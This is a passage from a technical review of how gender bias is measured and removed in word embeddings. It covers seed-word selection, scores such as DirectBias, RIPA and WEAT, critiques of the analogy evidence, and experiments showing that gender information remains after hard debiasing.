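"Male" and "female" are the most explicit gender pair but one of the worst seeds. In ELMo, the first two components of this pair did not separate "man" from "woman", whereas those of "John" and "Mary" did. The pair also contributes very little to the gender direction in the Google News vectors. People rarely use "male" and "female" as ordinary words for a person, and instead use them for animals ("the male parrot") or to mark an exception ("the male model").

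### Number of seeds

More pairs should help, because the peculiarities of individual words partly average out. Antoniak and Mimno cite an earlier study that found small improvements from adding pairs. The number also affects the usual check on a direction. Suppose that all n differences have the same length and that any two of them have cosine c, where c is not negative. The first component then explains the share

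(1 + (n − 1)c) / n

If the seed pairs were completely unrelated, the first principal component would explain 10% of the variance for ten pairs and 50% for two. The Responsibly library requires at least 50%, so its threshold can never rule out a list of two pairs. The percentage is only meaningful in comparison with lists of the same length.

Unequal lists cause a different problem. If a researcher pools a few pronouns with hundreds of first names, the names dominate the principal components simply because there are more of them. Sedoc and Ungar suggest handling each type of word separately with a conceptor, a matrix that shrinks directions instead of deleting them. A component with variance σ keeps the fraction

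α⁻² / (σ + α⁻²)

of its length, where α sets the strength. With α = 1, a component with variance 3 keeps a quarter of its length and one with variance 0.1 keeps about nine tenths. The researcher then combines the conceptors for pronouns, names and so on with a rule that gives every list the same importance, whatever its length. The evidence that this improves debiasing consists of plots of six words in BERT, so it is suggestive at best.

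### Frequency and reliability

Rare words have less stable vectors because they have fewer training examples. A seed that is common in one collection may be rare or absent in another, as often happens with names. Frequency differences within a pair also matter. Antoniak and Mimno report that Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that WEAT requires paired seeds of similar frequency, and that a researcher could pick seeds to produce a desired result.

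In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) tested how stable gender scores are. They used 23 gender pairs, three collections of text (Wikipedia and two Reddit forums) and two training programs, skip-gram and GloVe. For each combination of text and program, they trained 32 embeddings that differed only in their random starting values.

Most scores changed little across these 32 runs. Scores were more stable for frequent words than for rare ones, and for singular pairs such as "boy" and "girl" than for plurals such as "boys" and "girls". The choice of training program mattered much more than the choice of text.

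Scores were also mostly consistent across the 23 pairs. This supports averaging over many pairs, but it doesn't show that the pairs are interchangeable, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Antoniak and Mimno. Du and colleagues measured consistency with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic from psychological testing that rises with the number of items, and counted values above 0.7 as acceptable. With 23 pairs whose scores have equal variance, alpha reaches 0.7 when the average correlation between scores from different pairs is only 0.09. Earlier work that Du and colleagues cite found that swapping one gender pair for another can reverse the direction of a word's score.

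The scoring rule mattered more. Du and colleagues compared three rules: the difference between a word's cosines with "he" and "she" (or another pair), RIPA (the inner product of the unnormalized word vector with the direction), and a count of male-leaning and female-leaning words among the 100 nearest neighbours. Agreement between the rules was low, although their scores correlated at between 0.84 and 0.92. The agreement statistic is stricter than a correlation because it also falls if one rule gives more widely spread scores than another. Du and colleagues' suggestion that the rules may measure very different aspects of bias may therefore be too strong.

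Du and colleagues tested whether the measures give consistent results, but not whether they measure gender bias. Consistency doesn't establish that, because a direction that separated adults from children could give equally consistent results.

### How to test a seed set

Despite their criticisms, Antoniak and Mimno consider seeds useful and probably unavoidable. Someone has to specify which concept a direction should represent, and a list of words at least lets others inspect that choice. Gender in English is also a favourable case because pronouns and family words come in natural pairs, and most of them are common. These pairs gave a dominant component both in vectors trained on 7 million words of newspaper text and in the Google News vectors, which were trained on 100 billion words. Race, religion and class have fewer obvious pairs, and their seeds need more testing.

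Human ratings can supplement seed words or replace them. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space* (2024) combines the two, since each may reduce the noise in the other. Neu, Dillon and Erk compute directions for properties of verbs, such as movement, from ratings alone. Researchers who use ratings must still choose the words and the raters.

Boutyline and Johnston's PairDir (2023), one of several recent tests of seed quality, measures how close each pair's difference vector is to being parallel to the others. text2map's *Juxtaposing "Anchor" Terms* explains it with worked examples. For a direction from hard to soft in the Google News vectors, "soft" and "hard" scored 0.297, "softest" and "hardest" 0.256, and "delicate" and "dense" −0.004. To replace "delicate", Boutyline and Johnston tried about 100,000 other words and then read through the 100 that scored highest. This reading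 is necessary because a high score shows only that a word fits the other pairs, which may all be wrong in the same way.

Taylor, Stoltz and colleagues (2026), in *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces*, test a whole seed list at once. They simulate documents full of seed words, gradually replace the seeds with other words, and measure how steeply the documents' similarity to the direction falls. They also give baselines for judging the slope and check the method against dictionaries and social media posts that experts labelled.

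*Anchoring race* (2026) applies statistical tests to seed words for race in word vectors trained on American news, South African news and Wikipedia. Directions built by contrasting sub-Saharan African names with European names were the most stable across the three sets of vectors and agreed best with human ratings. American names, which much of the earlier research relied on, transferred less well.

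Even good seeds may not give a direction with a neutral midpoint. *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026) found that 180 everyday words that should have no connection with race tended to lie closer to the European names than to the African ones. Word frequency may explain part of this tilt, and the five people who judged which words were neutral hardly agreed with one another. Still, the result is a reason to check where ordinary words lie before treating a small lean towards one group as bias.

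Antoniak and Mimno recommend tracing where seeds come from, examining their features, comparing them with alternatives and publishing the full list. Together with the later tests, this suggests the following procedure:

1. Define the concept and record the source of every seed. Remove words that express a stereotype, unless the stereotype is what the study is about.
2. Count how often each seed occurs in the training text and read some of the sentences. Drop words that are rare or usually have another meaning, and match partners by frequency and part of speech.
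3. Look for words that appear on both sides. Check the cosine between the two averages, since very similar sets leave little to measure.
4. Compare each pair's difference with the others, as PairDir does, and reconsider pairs that score near zero.
5. Shuffle the pairs many times. If the intended pairing does not explain more variance than most of the shuffled ones, find out why before using it.
6. Read the words at both ends of the direction, and check that it separates relevant words that were not among the seeds. "Uncle" and "aunt" could serve for the ten gender pairs of 2016.
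7. Repeat the final measurement with a different seed set for the same concept and, if the training text is available, with embeddings trained on resampled documents. Report the range of results.

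## Whether the direction measures social bias

Hard debiasing assumes that a neutral word's position along the bias direction g shows how strongly people associate the word with women or men. A good seed list does not guarantee this. If the position also reflects how common the word is or which people the news mentions, neutralizing removes that information too. In that case, a position of zero is weak evidence that a stereotype is gone.

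### DirectBias and indirect bias

Bolukbasi and colleagues combine the positions of individual words into one score for an embedding:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

N is the set of neutral words, |N| is the number of words in it, and the sum runs over every word w in N. With c = 1, the score is the average size of the words' gender components. With c = 0, any word with a gender component counts as 1, however small that component. The researchers suggest this strict setting for uses such as college admissions, where even a slight preference would be unacceptable. But noise gives practically every vector some gender component, so almost any embedding would score 1 before debiasing.

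DirectBias with c = 1 is 0.08 for 327 occupations in the Google News vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that many occupation words have a substantial gender component. Random vectors in 300 dimensions would score about 0.046 on any fixed direction, so the occupations score a little under twice the chance level. The score counts association with either gender, so "nurse" and "architect" both raise it.

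A second score measures indirect bias, as the share of the similarity between two neutral words that comes from gender. If w⊥ and v⊥ are what remains of two vectors after subtracting their projections on g, then

β(w, v) = [ w · v − cos(w⊥, v⊥) ] / (w · v)

For "softball", β was 67% with "receptionist", 38% with "homemaker" and −1% with "pitcher". β can be high without a strong gender association. If two words each have a gender component of 0.2, β is about 65% when their cosine similarity is 0.06 but only 4% when it is 0.5. The 67% may therefore be high mainly because "softball" and "receptionist" have little else in common.

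### Agreement with people's judgements

The best-known evidence that the direction tracks stereotypes is a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowd ratings and a correlation of 0.81 between two embeddings. Both come from she − he alone, so they support the ten-pair direction g only indirectly. The correlation of 0.51 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ranks. The correlation of 0.81 shows that the ordering is repeatable, but two embeddings can share the same error.

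The ten defining pairs looked better as classifiers, with accuracies from 75% to 93%. However, the test words were the ones crowd workers suggested most often, so they were clear cases.

Bias is harder to measure for less obvious words. *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?* (2020) compared embedding scores with four sets of survey data. The scores ranked 82.1% of the beliefs in Bolukbasi and colleagues' data correctly, and between 71% and 75% in the other three sets. Accuracy was almost perfect for extreme beliefs, on which people tend to agree, but varied much more for neutral or disputed ones. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from whichever embedding measure worked best for each set and type of belief. Hard debiasing changes about 99% of the filtered vocabulary, and most of those words are probably not extreme cases.

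### How much the answer depends on the pair

*Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson, 2020) tests whether gender scores stay the same under changes that should not affect them. The paper uses the Google News vectors and treats each of the ten defining pairs as an annotator labelling 320 professions female or male. It compares the three kinds of score that Du and colleagues later examined: the projection on the difference between a pair's two words (for a single pair, the same as WEAT's word score), RIPA, and Gonen and Goldberg's count of female-leaning and male-leaning neighbours.

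The table gives kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The last two columns compare the scores with the correct or expected gender, averaged over the ten pairs.

| Score | Across the ten pairs | Singular and plural | Animal names | Stereotyped traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| RIPA | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
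| Neighbour count | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

With projection or RIPA, only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way for all ten pairs. Under RIPA, "surgeon" leaned male with she–he and female with woman–man. Under projection with she–he, "surgeon" leaned male but "surgeons" leaned female. Capitalization also mattered, since the labels from "gal" and "guy" hardly agreed with those from "Gal" and "Guy" (kappa was 0.03 for projection).

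The animal names were 13 pairs such as "hen" and "rooster". Because half of them are female, a kappa of 0.42 means about 71% of the labels were correct. The 58 trait words came from the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 psychological questionnaire that lists traits considered desirable in women, such as "compassionate", and in men, such as "assertive". For these words, a kappa of 0.17 means about 59% of the labels were correct. Kappa on the traits was above average for she–he, at 0.35, but only 0.07 for woman–man.

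Some of these errors may not come from the scores themselves. "Bull" has meanings in finance and sport, and a list of traits from 1974 may not match the stereotypes in recent news. A change of sign also means little for a word whose score is near zero. But Zhang and colleagues found that switching pairs moved a profession's score by at least one standard deviation about two thirds of the time. They calculated the standard deviation from the scores of the 48,088 words left after filtering the 50,000 most frequent words.

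Much of the disagreement is explained by the angles between the ten pairs' difference vectors. These vectors have an average cosine of 0.5 with one another, which is high for word vectors but still means an angle of 60 degrees. Two directions 60 degrees apart give opposite signs to a third of randomly chosen vectors, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.33, only moderately below the observed 0.45.

Zhang and colleagues tested single pairs, not the direction that Bolukbasi and colleagues compute from all ten. Combining pairs should help, since each pair's difference typically lies about 39 degrees from g, and projecting random vectors onto two directions that far apart would give opposite signs only about 22% of the time. The results therefore count most strongly against studies that rely on one pair, including the original crowd correlation and the analogy search.

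### What the famous analogy shows

Zhang and colleagues also argue that "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" reflects similarity between words rather than gender bias. The closer "woman" is to "man", the closer the result of computer programmer − man + woman is to "computer programmer". In the Google News vectors, "man" and "woman" are each other's nearest neighbours, with a cosine similarity of 0.77. "Computer programmer" and "homemaker" have a similarity of 0.50, far above the average of 0.13 for random pairs, so the search may simply return a word similar to "computer programmer".

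The same analogy question can return a different word even when the input has nothing to do with gender. "Man is to apple as woman is to …" gives "apples". A larger test used 550 word pairs from a standard analogy test, leaving out family words. With the first word of each pair as x, the search "man is to x as woman is to …" returned the second word 22% of the time, and 76% of the time when the pair was a singular and its plural.

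This shows that an analogy can produce an answer without any gender relation, but it does not fully explain "homemaker". For vectors of length one, the search ranks each candidate word d by

d · computer programmer + d · (woman − man)

The first term is higher for words similar to "computer programmer", and the second is higher for words closer to "woman" than to "man". The first term keeps the answer near "computer programmer", but the second can determine which nearby word scores highest. One could test whether it does here by swapping "man" and "woman", or by checking whether "homemaker" is already the nearest neighbour of "computer programmer". Zhang and colleagues report neither test.

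The ban on returning words from the question adds another distortion. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, point out that it rules out "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor", which is arguably the unbiased answer. When they lifted the ban, the standard method returned "doctor" instead of "gynecologist" and "computer_programmer" instead of "homemaker".

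These answers do not show that the embedding is unbiased. Without the ban, accuracy on the standard analogy test fell from 74% to 21%, often because the program completed "man is to king as woman is to …" with "king". A method that misses "queen" would also miss many stereotypes. Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings contain human biases and object only to using analogies to detect them.

Bolukbasi and colleagues' analogy generator searches for both words of a pair, so it is less open to selective questions. But it also cannot pair a word with itself, because the difference would be zero, and its settings affect the results. For "man is to doctor as woman is to …", Nissim and colleagues got "midwife" with the original settings, "nurse" with a slightly stricter limit on distance, and "gynecologist" with a vocabulary of 100,000 words. "Computer_programmer" is the 57,255th most frequent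 entry, so it was not in the generator's filtered vocabulary, and the analogy in the title of Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper came from the standard method.

The generator ranks word pairs by how well they match she − he, and allows any distance up to 1 between the two words. Zhang and colleagues wrongly describe it as requiring a distance of exactly 1, and they go too far in saying that it simply returns similar words.

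Researchers can also choose which answers to report. According to Nissim and colleagues, Manzini and colleagues accidentally reversed their queries in the first version of *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, so the analogy they had found was "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They looked through the top results and still found answers that seemed to show the expected bias.

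### RIPA

Ethayarajh and colleagues designed RIPA, the inner product w · g without rescaling w, to have a clearer interpretation than other scores. Its link to word counts follows in a few steps for a single pair x and y. In an idealized skip-gram embedding, the inner product of w with the context vector of x equals

log [ P(w, x) / (P(w) P(x)) ] − log k

where k is the number of random words in negative sampling. Subtracting the same expression for y cancels P(w) and log k. If word and context vectors also differ only by a constant factor, the result is

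RIPA(w) = K log [ P(w | x) / P(w | y) ]

K depends on the seed words x and y but not on w. It is smaller when the seed words are less related, so RIPA does not exaggerate an association just because x and y are far apart. If "nurse" were four times as likely to appear near "she" as near "he", the logarithm would be 1.39. If it were equally likely to appear near both, RIPA would be 0.

Ethayarajh and colleagues claim that RIPA is robust to the choice of pair, as long as the pairs have roughly the same difference vector. They say, for example, that exchanging king–queen for man–woman would make a negligible difference. When Zhang and colleagues made this exchange, the scores of 91 of the 320 professions (28%) changed sign. This shows that the two pairs' difference vectors are not similar enough in real embeddings to meet the condition, though it does not refute the mathematics.

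The choice of formula also matters less than the choice of word pair. When Zhang and colleagues kept the pair fixed, the RIPA and projection formulas agreed closely on the professions, with an average kappa of 0.83.

RIPA has no test of statistical significance. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that significance can't be tested from the vectors alone, because the reliability of an association depends on how many times the words occur together in the training text. The same argument applies to WEAT, whose p-values are calculated without these counts.

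### Associations in the text and in the vectors

RIPA has a counterpart in word counts, so Ethayarajh and colleagues could test whether training makes words more gendered than they are in the text. They trained skip-gram vectors on Wikipedia and compared each word's RIPA with the value expected from its co-occurrences, averaging both over the ten defining pairs. The table gives the average absolute value of the association.

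| Words | In the text | In the vectors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-specific (164) | 0.231 | 0.522 | +0.291 |
| Stereotyped (68) | 0.253 | 0.450 | +0.197 |
| Neutral (200) | 0.125 | 0.119 | −0.006 |

Neutral words, a random sample of fairly common words, were on average no more gendered in the vectors than in the text. Gender-specific and stereotyped words were considerably more gendered in the vectors. "Nurse" went from −0.190 in the text to −1.047 in the vectors (negative values are female). Not every word followed this pattern. "Doctor" leaned slightly female in the text, at −0.135, and was closer to neutral in the vectors, at −0.059.

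Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to shared contexts. "King" and "man" can have similar vectors because they appear near many of the same words, even if they rarely appear near each other. Vectors with a limited number of dimensions cannot reproduce all the co-occurrence counts exactly, so these indirect similarities influence them more.

How the researchers chose the words may account for some of the difference. The stereotyped and gender-specific words came from the 2016 analogies, which the generator had selected because their differences in another word2vec embedding were nearly parallel to she − he. Words selected for a strong gender component in one embedding are likely to have one in a similar embedding, whatever the text contains. The predicted values also depend on two constants that the researchers had to estimate. The contrast with neutral words is clear, but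 the size of the amplification is less certain.

Direct co-occurrence also may not be the right baseline, because phrases such as "male nurse" can make the counts go against the stereotype. A vector that is more gendered than the counts may be closer to what people believe.

### The flaws of WEAT

WEAT compares cosines, so it divides each inner product by the lengths of both vectors. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that this can make an unbiased word look biased when the attribute words differ in frequency. In theory and in experiments, the squared length of a word's vector depends linearly on the logarithm of its frequency. Suppose a neutral word w of length 1 has an inner product of 1 with both attribute words, x and y, but x has length 2 and y has length 2.5. The cosines are then 0.5 and 0.4, so w is scored as biased toward x although it is neutral. An unbiased word scores zero only if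 x and y are equally common.

They conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. The proof shows that WEAT can indicate bias in neutral words, but the same distortion can hide bias. In the example, if the inner product of w and y were 1.25, w would favour y, but both cosines would be 0.5.

Another proof covers tests with one word in each target set. If the two words have scores s₁ and s₂, the effect size is s₁ − s₂ divided by the standard deviation of the two scores. That standard deviation is half the gap between them, so the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the gap is.

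Ethayarajh and colleagues illustrate this with "door" and "curtain". "Door" is more male than "curtain" when the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "man" and "woman". Both results have the maximum effect size, 2, and a p-value of 0.

The p-values are weaker evidence than they appear because two words can be divided into two sets of one in only two ways, so the test can give only 0 or 0.5. Standard versions of WEAT use eight or more words per set, and their effect size is not forced to be 2. But the example shows, like the results for "surgeon", that choosing different gendered words can reverse a conclusion.

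Frequency is a practical problem for larger tests too. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023), Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues compared each word's average cosine with eight female seed words to its average cosine with eight male ones. In vectors trained on Wikipedia, common words tended to lean male. To test whether the content caused this, they shuffled all the words of Wikipedia five times and trained new vectors each time. Shuffled text contains no stereotypes, but common words still leaned male, with large effects for words that occur more than about 10,000 times.

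The likely reason is that the male seed words are more common. "He" appears 11.8 million times in the Wikipedia text and "she" 3.5 million times, and word vectors contain information about frequency. A score based directly on co-occurrence counts did not clearly depend on frequency, though it leaned slightly male at all frequencies.

Valentini and colleagues did not test the direction g, but it could have the same problem. Their counts cover six of the ten defining pairs, and in four of those the male word is more common. If the male words are consistently more common, g may partly capture word frequency.

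Researchers still use WEAT despite these criticisms. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) applies its word score to historical text and repeatedly resamples the word lists to reduce the influence of any one choice of words. Resampling does not correct for a difference in frequency that affects the whole list. *Guilt by Association* (2026), a study of bias in language models, uses GloVe vectors and the WEAT method to confirm which concepts count as female or male.

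### What would validate a bias score

Researchers can't observe social bias directly, so they have to infer it from something they can measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies standards from the social sciences to such measures. A measure should be reliable, meaning similar inputs give similar results, and valid, meaning it captures the intended concept. Validity is a matter of degree and needs several kinds of evidence. A measure should cover the whole concept, agree with trusted measures of the same thing, predict related facts and not respond to unrelated ones.

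The shuffled Wikipedia text is a good test of whether a score responds to something unrelated, because the correct score is known to be zero. Random word lists are another control. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2026) compared gender scores in vectors trained on tweets with statistics on gender gaps. The scores for some themed word lists matched related statistics, while the scores for four random lists never explained more than 9% of the variation between countries in any gender gap.

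Bommasani and Liang (2024), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, tested whether several scores predict employment in the United States. They gave every score the same seed words and used 104 professions. An earlier version, *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022), has the rank correlations:

| Score | With employment in 2010 | With changes from 1900 to 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| DirectBias | 0.047 | 0.261 |
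| RIPA | 0.065 | 0.261 |
| WEAT's word score | 0.505 | 0.709 |
| Bommasani and Liang | 0.420 | 0.830 |

The two scores that use a principal component did badly, and those that average over seed words did well. Bommasani and Liang suspect that the first principal component is unreliable for fine distinctions.

A calculation error could also explain the low correlations. In their results, DirectBias for the Google News vectors is 0.050 before debiasing, well below the original 0.08 and close to the 0.046 expected for a random direction. Hard debiasing lowers it only to 0.041, although it should be zero for every neutralized word. Their direction may have captured little gender information. This could happen if they ran ordinary PCA on the differences between seed words and the software subtracted the average difference. Different seed words could also explain part of the gap. The low correlations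 are therefore weak evidence against g itself.

Even a high correlation with employment would not show that a score measures a stereotype, because the score may only reflect who does the job. Bommasani and Liang argue that bias exists only relative to a reference, which researchers should state. Their score converts a word's similarity to each group into shares and measures the distance from the reference shares. If "scientist" has a cosine of 0.3 with the male average and 0.2 with the female average, the shares are 60% and 40%. The bias is then 0.2 relative to an equal split and zero relative to a workforce that is 60% male.

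"Librarian" shows how a word's usage can differ from the stereotype. Most American librarians are women, and the word leans female in the Google News and GloVe vectors. In Wikipedia's text it leans male, according to both word counts and human annotators. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* explains that Wikipedia mostly discusses librarians in senior posts, such as the Librarian of Congress, who were historically men. The male score accurately describes the text, but it doesn't show that people think of librarians as men.

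The evidence that a score measures stereotypes would be stronger if the score still predicted people's judgements after accounting for a word's frequency, its different senses and the actual share of women in the job. The crowd correlation of 0.51 does not adjust for any of these. The test should also include words in the middle of the range, and the result should hold for different seed pairs.

A score would also need to cover gender associations outside the chosen direction. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) repeats an objection from 2020 that gender information is spread over hundreds of directions, of which g is only one. Hard debiasing brings DirectBias to zero by construction, but DirectBias measures bias only along g. Bommasani and Liang deliberately provide no procedure for optimizing vectors against their own score because they doubt that such optimization would make language technology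 less harmful.

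## What remains after the direction is removed

After hard debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he". In 2019, Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that removing projections onto the bias direction can be equivalent to training on unbiased text. The same year, Gonen and Goldberg showed that they could still tell which words had originally been biased toward female or male. The two groups drew very different conclusions about what debiasing achieves, but their results are compatible because the proof is about how neutral words relate to listed gendered words, and the experiments are mostly about how neutral words relate to one another.

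### What removal guarantees

Skip-gram and GloVe vectors approximately reproduce a table M of co-occurrence statistics from the training text. The entry for a word w and a context word x is the inner product of w's vector with the context vector of x, written x_c:

M(w, x) = w · x_c

Ethayarajh and colleagues start from a list of word pairs, such as "man" and "woman". They call a word w unbiased with respect to the list if M(w, x) = M(w, y) for every pair (x, y) on it. For "door" to be unbiased, for example, its entries in M for "man" and "woman" must be equal. This definition counts both "queen" and "nurse" as biased, so it does not distinguish gender that is part of a word's meaning from a stereotype.

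Their debiasing theorem uses the subspace B spanned by all the pair differences x − y. Suppose one subtracts its projection on B from every word that is not on the list. The new word vectors and the old context vectors then give a table that is unbiased with respect to the list. The proof has three steps:

1. If the vectors reproduce M exactly, M(w, x) equals M(w, y) only when w · (x_c − y_c) = 0.
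2. If every context vector is the matching word vector multiplied by the same constant λ, then w · (x_c − y_c) = λ w · (x − y).
3. Subtracting the projection on B makes w perpendicular to every x − y, so both sides are zero.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The vectors must reproduce the table without error. Real embeddings do not. In the measurements by Ethayarajh and colleagues, "nurse" was more than five times as strongly associated with women in the vectors as in the text.
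- The context vectors must be a constant multiple of the word vectors. This follows if the mapping from one set to the other preserves their relative geometry and involves no reflections.
- Nobody may rescale the vectors to length one before the projection.
- B must be the full span of the differences, not just their first principal component.
- The guarantee covers only the pairs on the list.

Bolukbasi and colleagues rescale the vectors first and remove only one component, so the theorem does not apply to their embedding. Equalizing guarantees instead that each neutral word is equally far from both words of a listed pair, regardless of how well the vectors fit the text. This guarantee covers only distances in the altered space and does not establish what an unbiased text would have produced.

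Hard debiasing can leave a word biased along gender pairs that were not used as seeds. Suppose that woman − man is (1, 0, 0), policewoman − policeman is (0.8, 0.3, 0), and "patrol" is (0.1, 0.4, 0.9). The inner product of "patrol" with policewoman − policeman is 0.20. Removing the woman − man direction sets the first coordinate of "patrol" to zero, which lowers the inner product to 0.12, so "patrol" is still more strongly associated with "policewoman" than with "policeman". Ethayarajh and colleagues use the same two pairs to explain why they cannot claim that a word is free of all gender.

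Even if every condition holds, the theorem shows only that a word's entries for the two words in each listed gendered pair become equal. "Receptionist" and "softball" are not such a pair, so the association between them can remain.

### Why neutral words stay close together

Removing g changes the similarity of two neutral words only through the product of their gender components. If two vectors of length one have a cosine of 0.5 and gender components of 0.2 each, their new cosine is

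(0.5 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.2²) = 0.46 / 0.96 ≈ 0.479

If two words have a cosine of 0.5, and one leans female and the other male with a component of 0.2 each, removing the gender direction raises their cosine to about 0.563. Most pairs change less, because 0.2 is two and a half times the average of 0.08 that Bolukbasi and colleagues reported for occupation names in the Google News vectors. Shifts of this size can reorder a list of neighbours, but they will not break up a group of words that have much else in common.

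The indirect-bias score β, which expresses this change as a share of the original similarity, is about 4% for the first pair.

Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupation names onto the difference softball − football to see how debiasing affects associations that are due more to gender. The table lists the five occupations nearest the "softball" end, with their β for "softball" before debiasing.

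| Rank | Before debiasing | β | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pitcher | −1% | pitcher |
| 2 | bookkeeper | 20% | infielder |
| 3 | receptionist | 67% | major leaguer |
| 4 | registered nurse | 29% | bookkeeper |
| 5 | waitress | 35% | investigator |

At the "football" end, "footballer" (2%) stayed in first place, while "businessman" (31%) dropped down the list. Most of the new words at the "softball" end are about baseball, which is a clear improvement. But "bookkeeper", which has no obvious connection with softball, only fell from second place to fourth. Bolukbasi and colleagues call the improvement qualitative because they had no independent way to determine how much of an association is due to gender. They note that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male but are similar for good reasons.

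β cannot measure what debiasing leaves behind. Neutralized words have no component along g, so β calculated from their new vectors is zero for every pair. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (2021) makes a related criticism, that β relies on a limited definition of gender association.

Kumar and colleagues partly avoid the problem by calculating β from the original vectors and looking up neighbours in the debiased ones. For each word, they count how many of its 100 nearest neighbours have a β above a threshold, then take a weighted average over the vocabulary. In a GloVe embedding of Wikipedia, hard debiasing lowered this average from 0.038 to 0.015 at a 5% threshold, and from 0.115 to 0.069 at a 3% threshold. Many of the associations that depended on g therefore disappeared. The low starting values also show that, even before debiasing, little of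 most neighbours' similarity came from g. This score also does not measure gender associations outside g.

### The experiments of Gonen and Goldberg

Gonen and Goldberg tested whether the neutral words still contained information about their former gender lean. They used the hard-debiased Google News vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had released, filtered the vocabulary as that team had, and excluded gender-specific words, leaving 26,189. They labelled each word female or male by its projection on he − she in the original vectors, then ran the same tests on the vectors from before and after debiasing.

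The clustering test used k-means, an algorithm that divides vectors into compact groups without seeing any labels, to split the 500 most female and 500 most male words into two groups. The test then measured how well these groups matched the words' male and female labels.

Gonen and Goldberg also tested whether words keep their gendered neighbours. After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to female words such as "she" than to male ones, but it may still be close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which also leaned female before debiasing. They therefore measured the share of a word's nearest neighbours that had originally leaned male and correlated it with the word's own original lean, both for the vocabulary and for a list of professions.

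They also trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words, half female and half male, and tested it on the other 4,000. The classifier was a support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which can draw curved boundaries between classes.

| Test | Original vectors | Hard-debiased vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters matching the labels | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Correlation between lean and neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 |
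| The same correlation for professions | 0.747 | 0.606 |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% |

Guessing would give about 50% on the clustering and classification tests, so most of the information remained. But the losses were not trivial. The classifier's errors rose from 70 to about 445 of the 4,000 words. For professions, the squared correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.37, so neighbours accounted for about a third less of the variation.

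The remaining experiments repeated three WEAT tests, with first names representing gender. Gonen and Goldberg used names because debiasing deals well with words such as "girl" and "brother". Male names were still more strongly associated than female names with career over family words (p-value 0), mathematics over the arts (0.00016), and science over the arts (0.0467, just below the usual threshold of 0.05). The paper doesn't report effect sizes or results for the original vectors, so these tests show that associations remained but not how much they had weakened.

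Vargas and Cotterell neutralized every word in the same embedding, and the effect size for names with career and family words fell from 1.622 to 1.327. In a GloVe embedding, it fell from 1.749 to 1.160. Both associations remained statistically significant. Their tests for mathematics and science were no longer significant in either embedding.

Gonen and Goldberg found the same problem with GN-GloVe, a method by Zhao and colleagues that trains new vectors with the aim of confining gender to the last coordinate, which users can then drop. The classifier still reached 96.53% accuracy, compared with 98.65% for ordinary GloVe vectors.

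Gonen and Goldberg acknowledge that Bolukbasi and colleagues found "a perfect solution to the problem of removing the gender direction". But they object that this direction is an indicator of bias, not the whole of it. They worry less about a word's closeness to "she" than about its closeness to other words with an implicit gender. They give the example of a program that learns to sort CVs from past hiring decisions that favoured men. Even if the program never sees an applicant's gender, it could learn to mark down a word that appears mostly in women's CVs.

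A program could learn to penalize the word "softball" without an embedding, by counting words in the old CVs. An embedding also lets it generalize. If "softball" and "netball" have similar vectors, a penalty learned for "softball" can carry over to "netball", even if "netball" never appeared in the training CVs. The experiments show that debiased vectors still allow this. Tests on applications are needed to find out whether real systems do it and how much harm results.

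### Attempts to replicate the results

Vargas and Cotterell repeated the classifier test in 2020 and found that much less information remained. Accuracy fell from 97.4% to 70.2% in the Google News vectors and from 97.8% to 75.7% in GloVe. In the Google News vectors, hard debiasing removed more than half of the classifier's advantage over the 50% expected by chance, whereas Gonen and Goldberg had found that it removed about a fifth.

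The reason for the gap is unclear. Vargas and Cotterell neutralized the whole vocabulary, but this does not obviously explain the difference, because the earlier test had left out the gender-specific words. The classifier settings may also have differed. But on the professions test, the correlation after debiasing was higher in the replication (0.675) than in Gonen and Goldberg's study (0.606). The replication confirms that information remains after debiasing but does not establish how much.

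Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues trained new word2vec embeddings on news text and Wikipedia. They labelled words using 23 family pairs from a standard analogy test instead of he − she alone. They scored the clusters with the V-measure, which is 1 if the clusters match the labels perfectly and 0 if the two are unrelated. The original vectors scored close to 1. Hard debiasing, in a version that also equalized pairs of first names, lowered the score by 11% for news text and only 1% for Wikipedia.

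Hall Maudslay and colleagues also tried changing the training text. For each document, they chose at random whether to swap gendered words and first names for their counterparts. This lowered the V-measure by 58% for news text, to 0.420, and by 39% for Wikipedia, to 0.609. They present this as the only method they tested that mitigates indirect bias.

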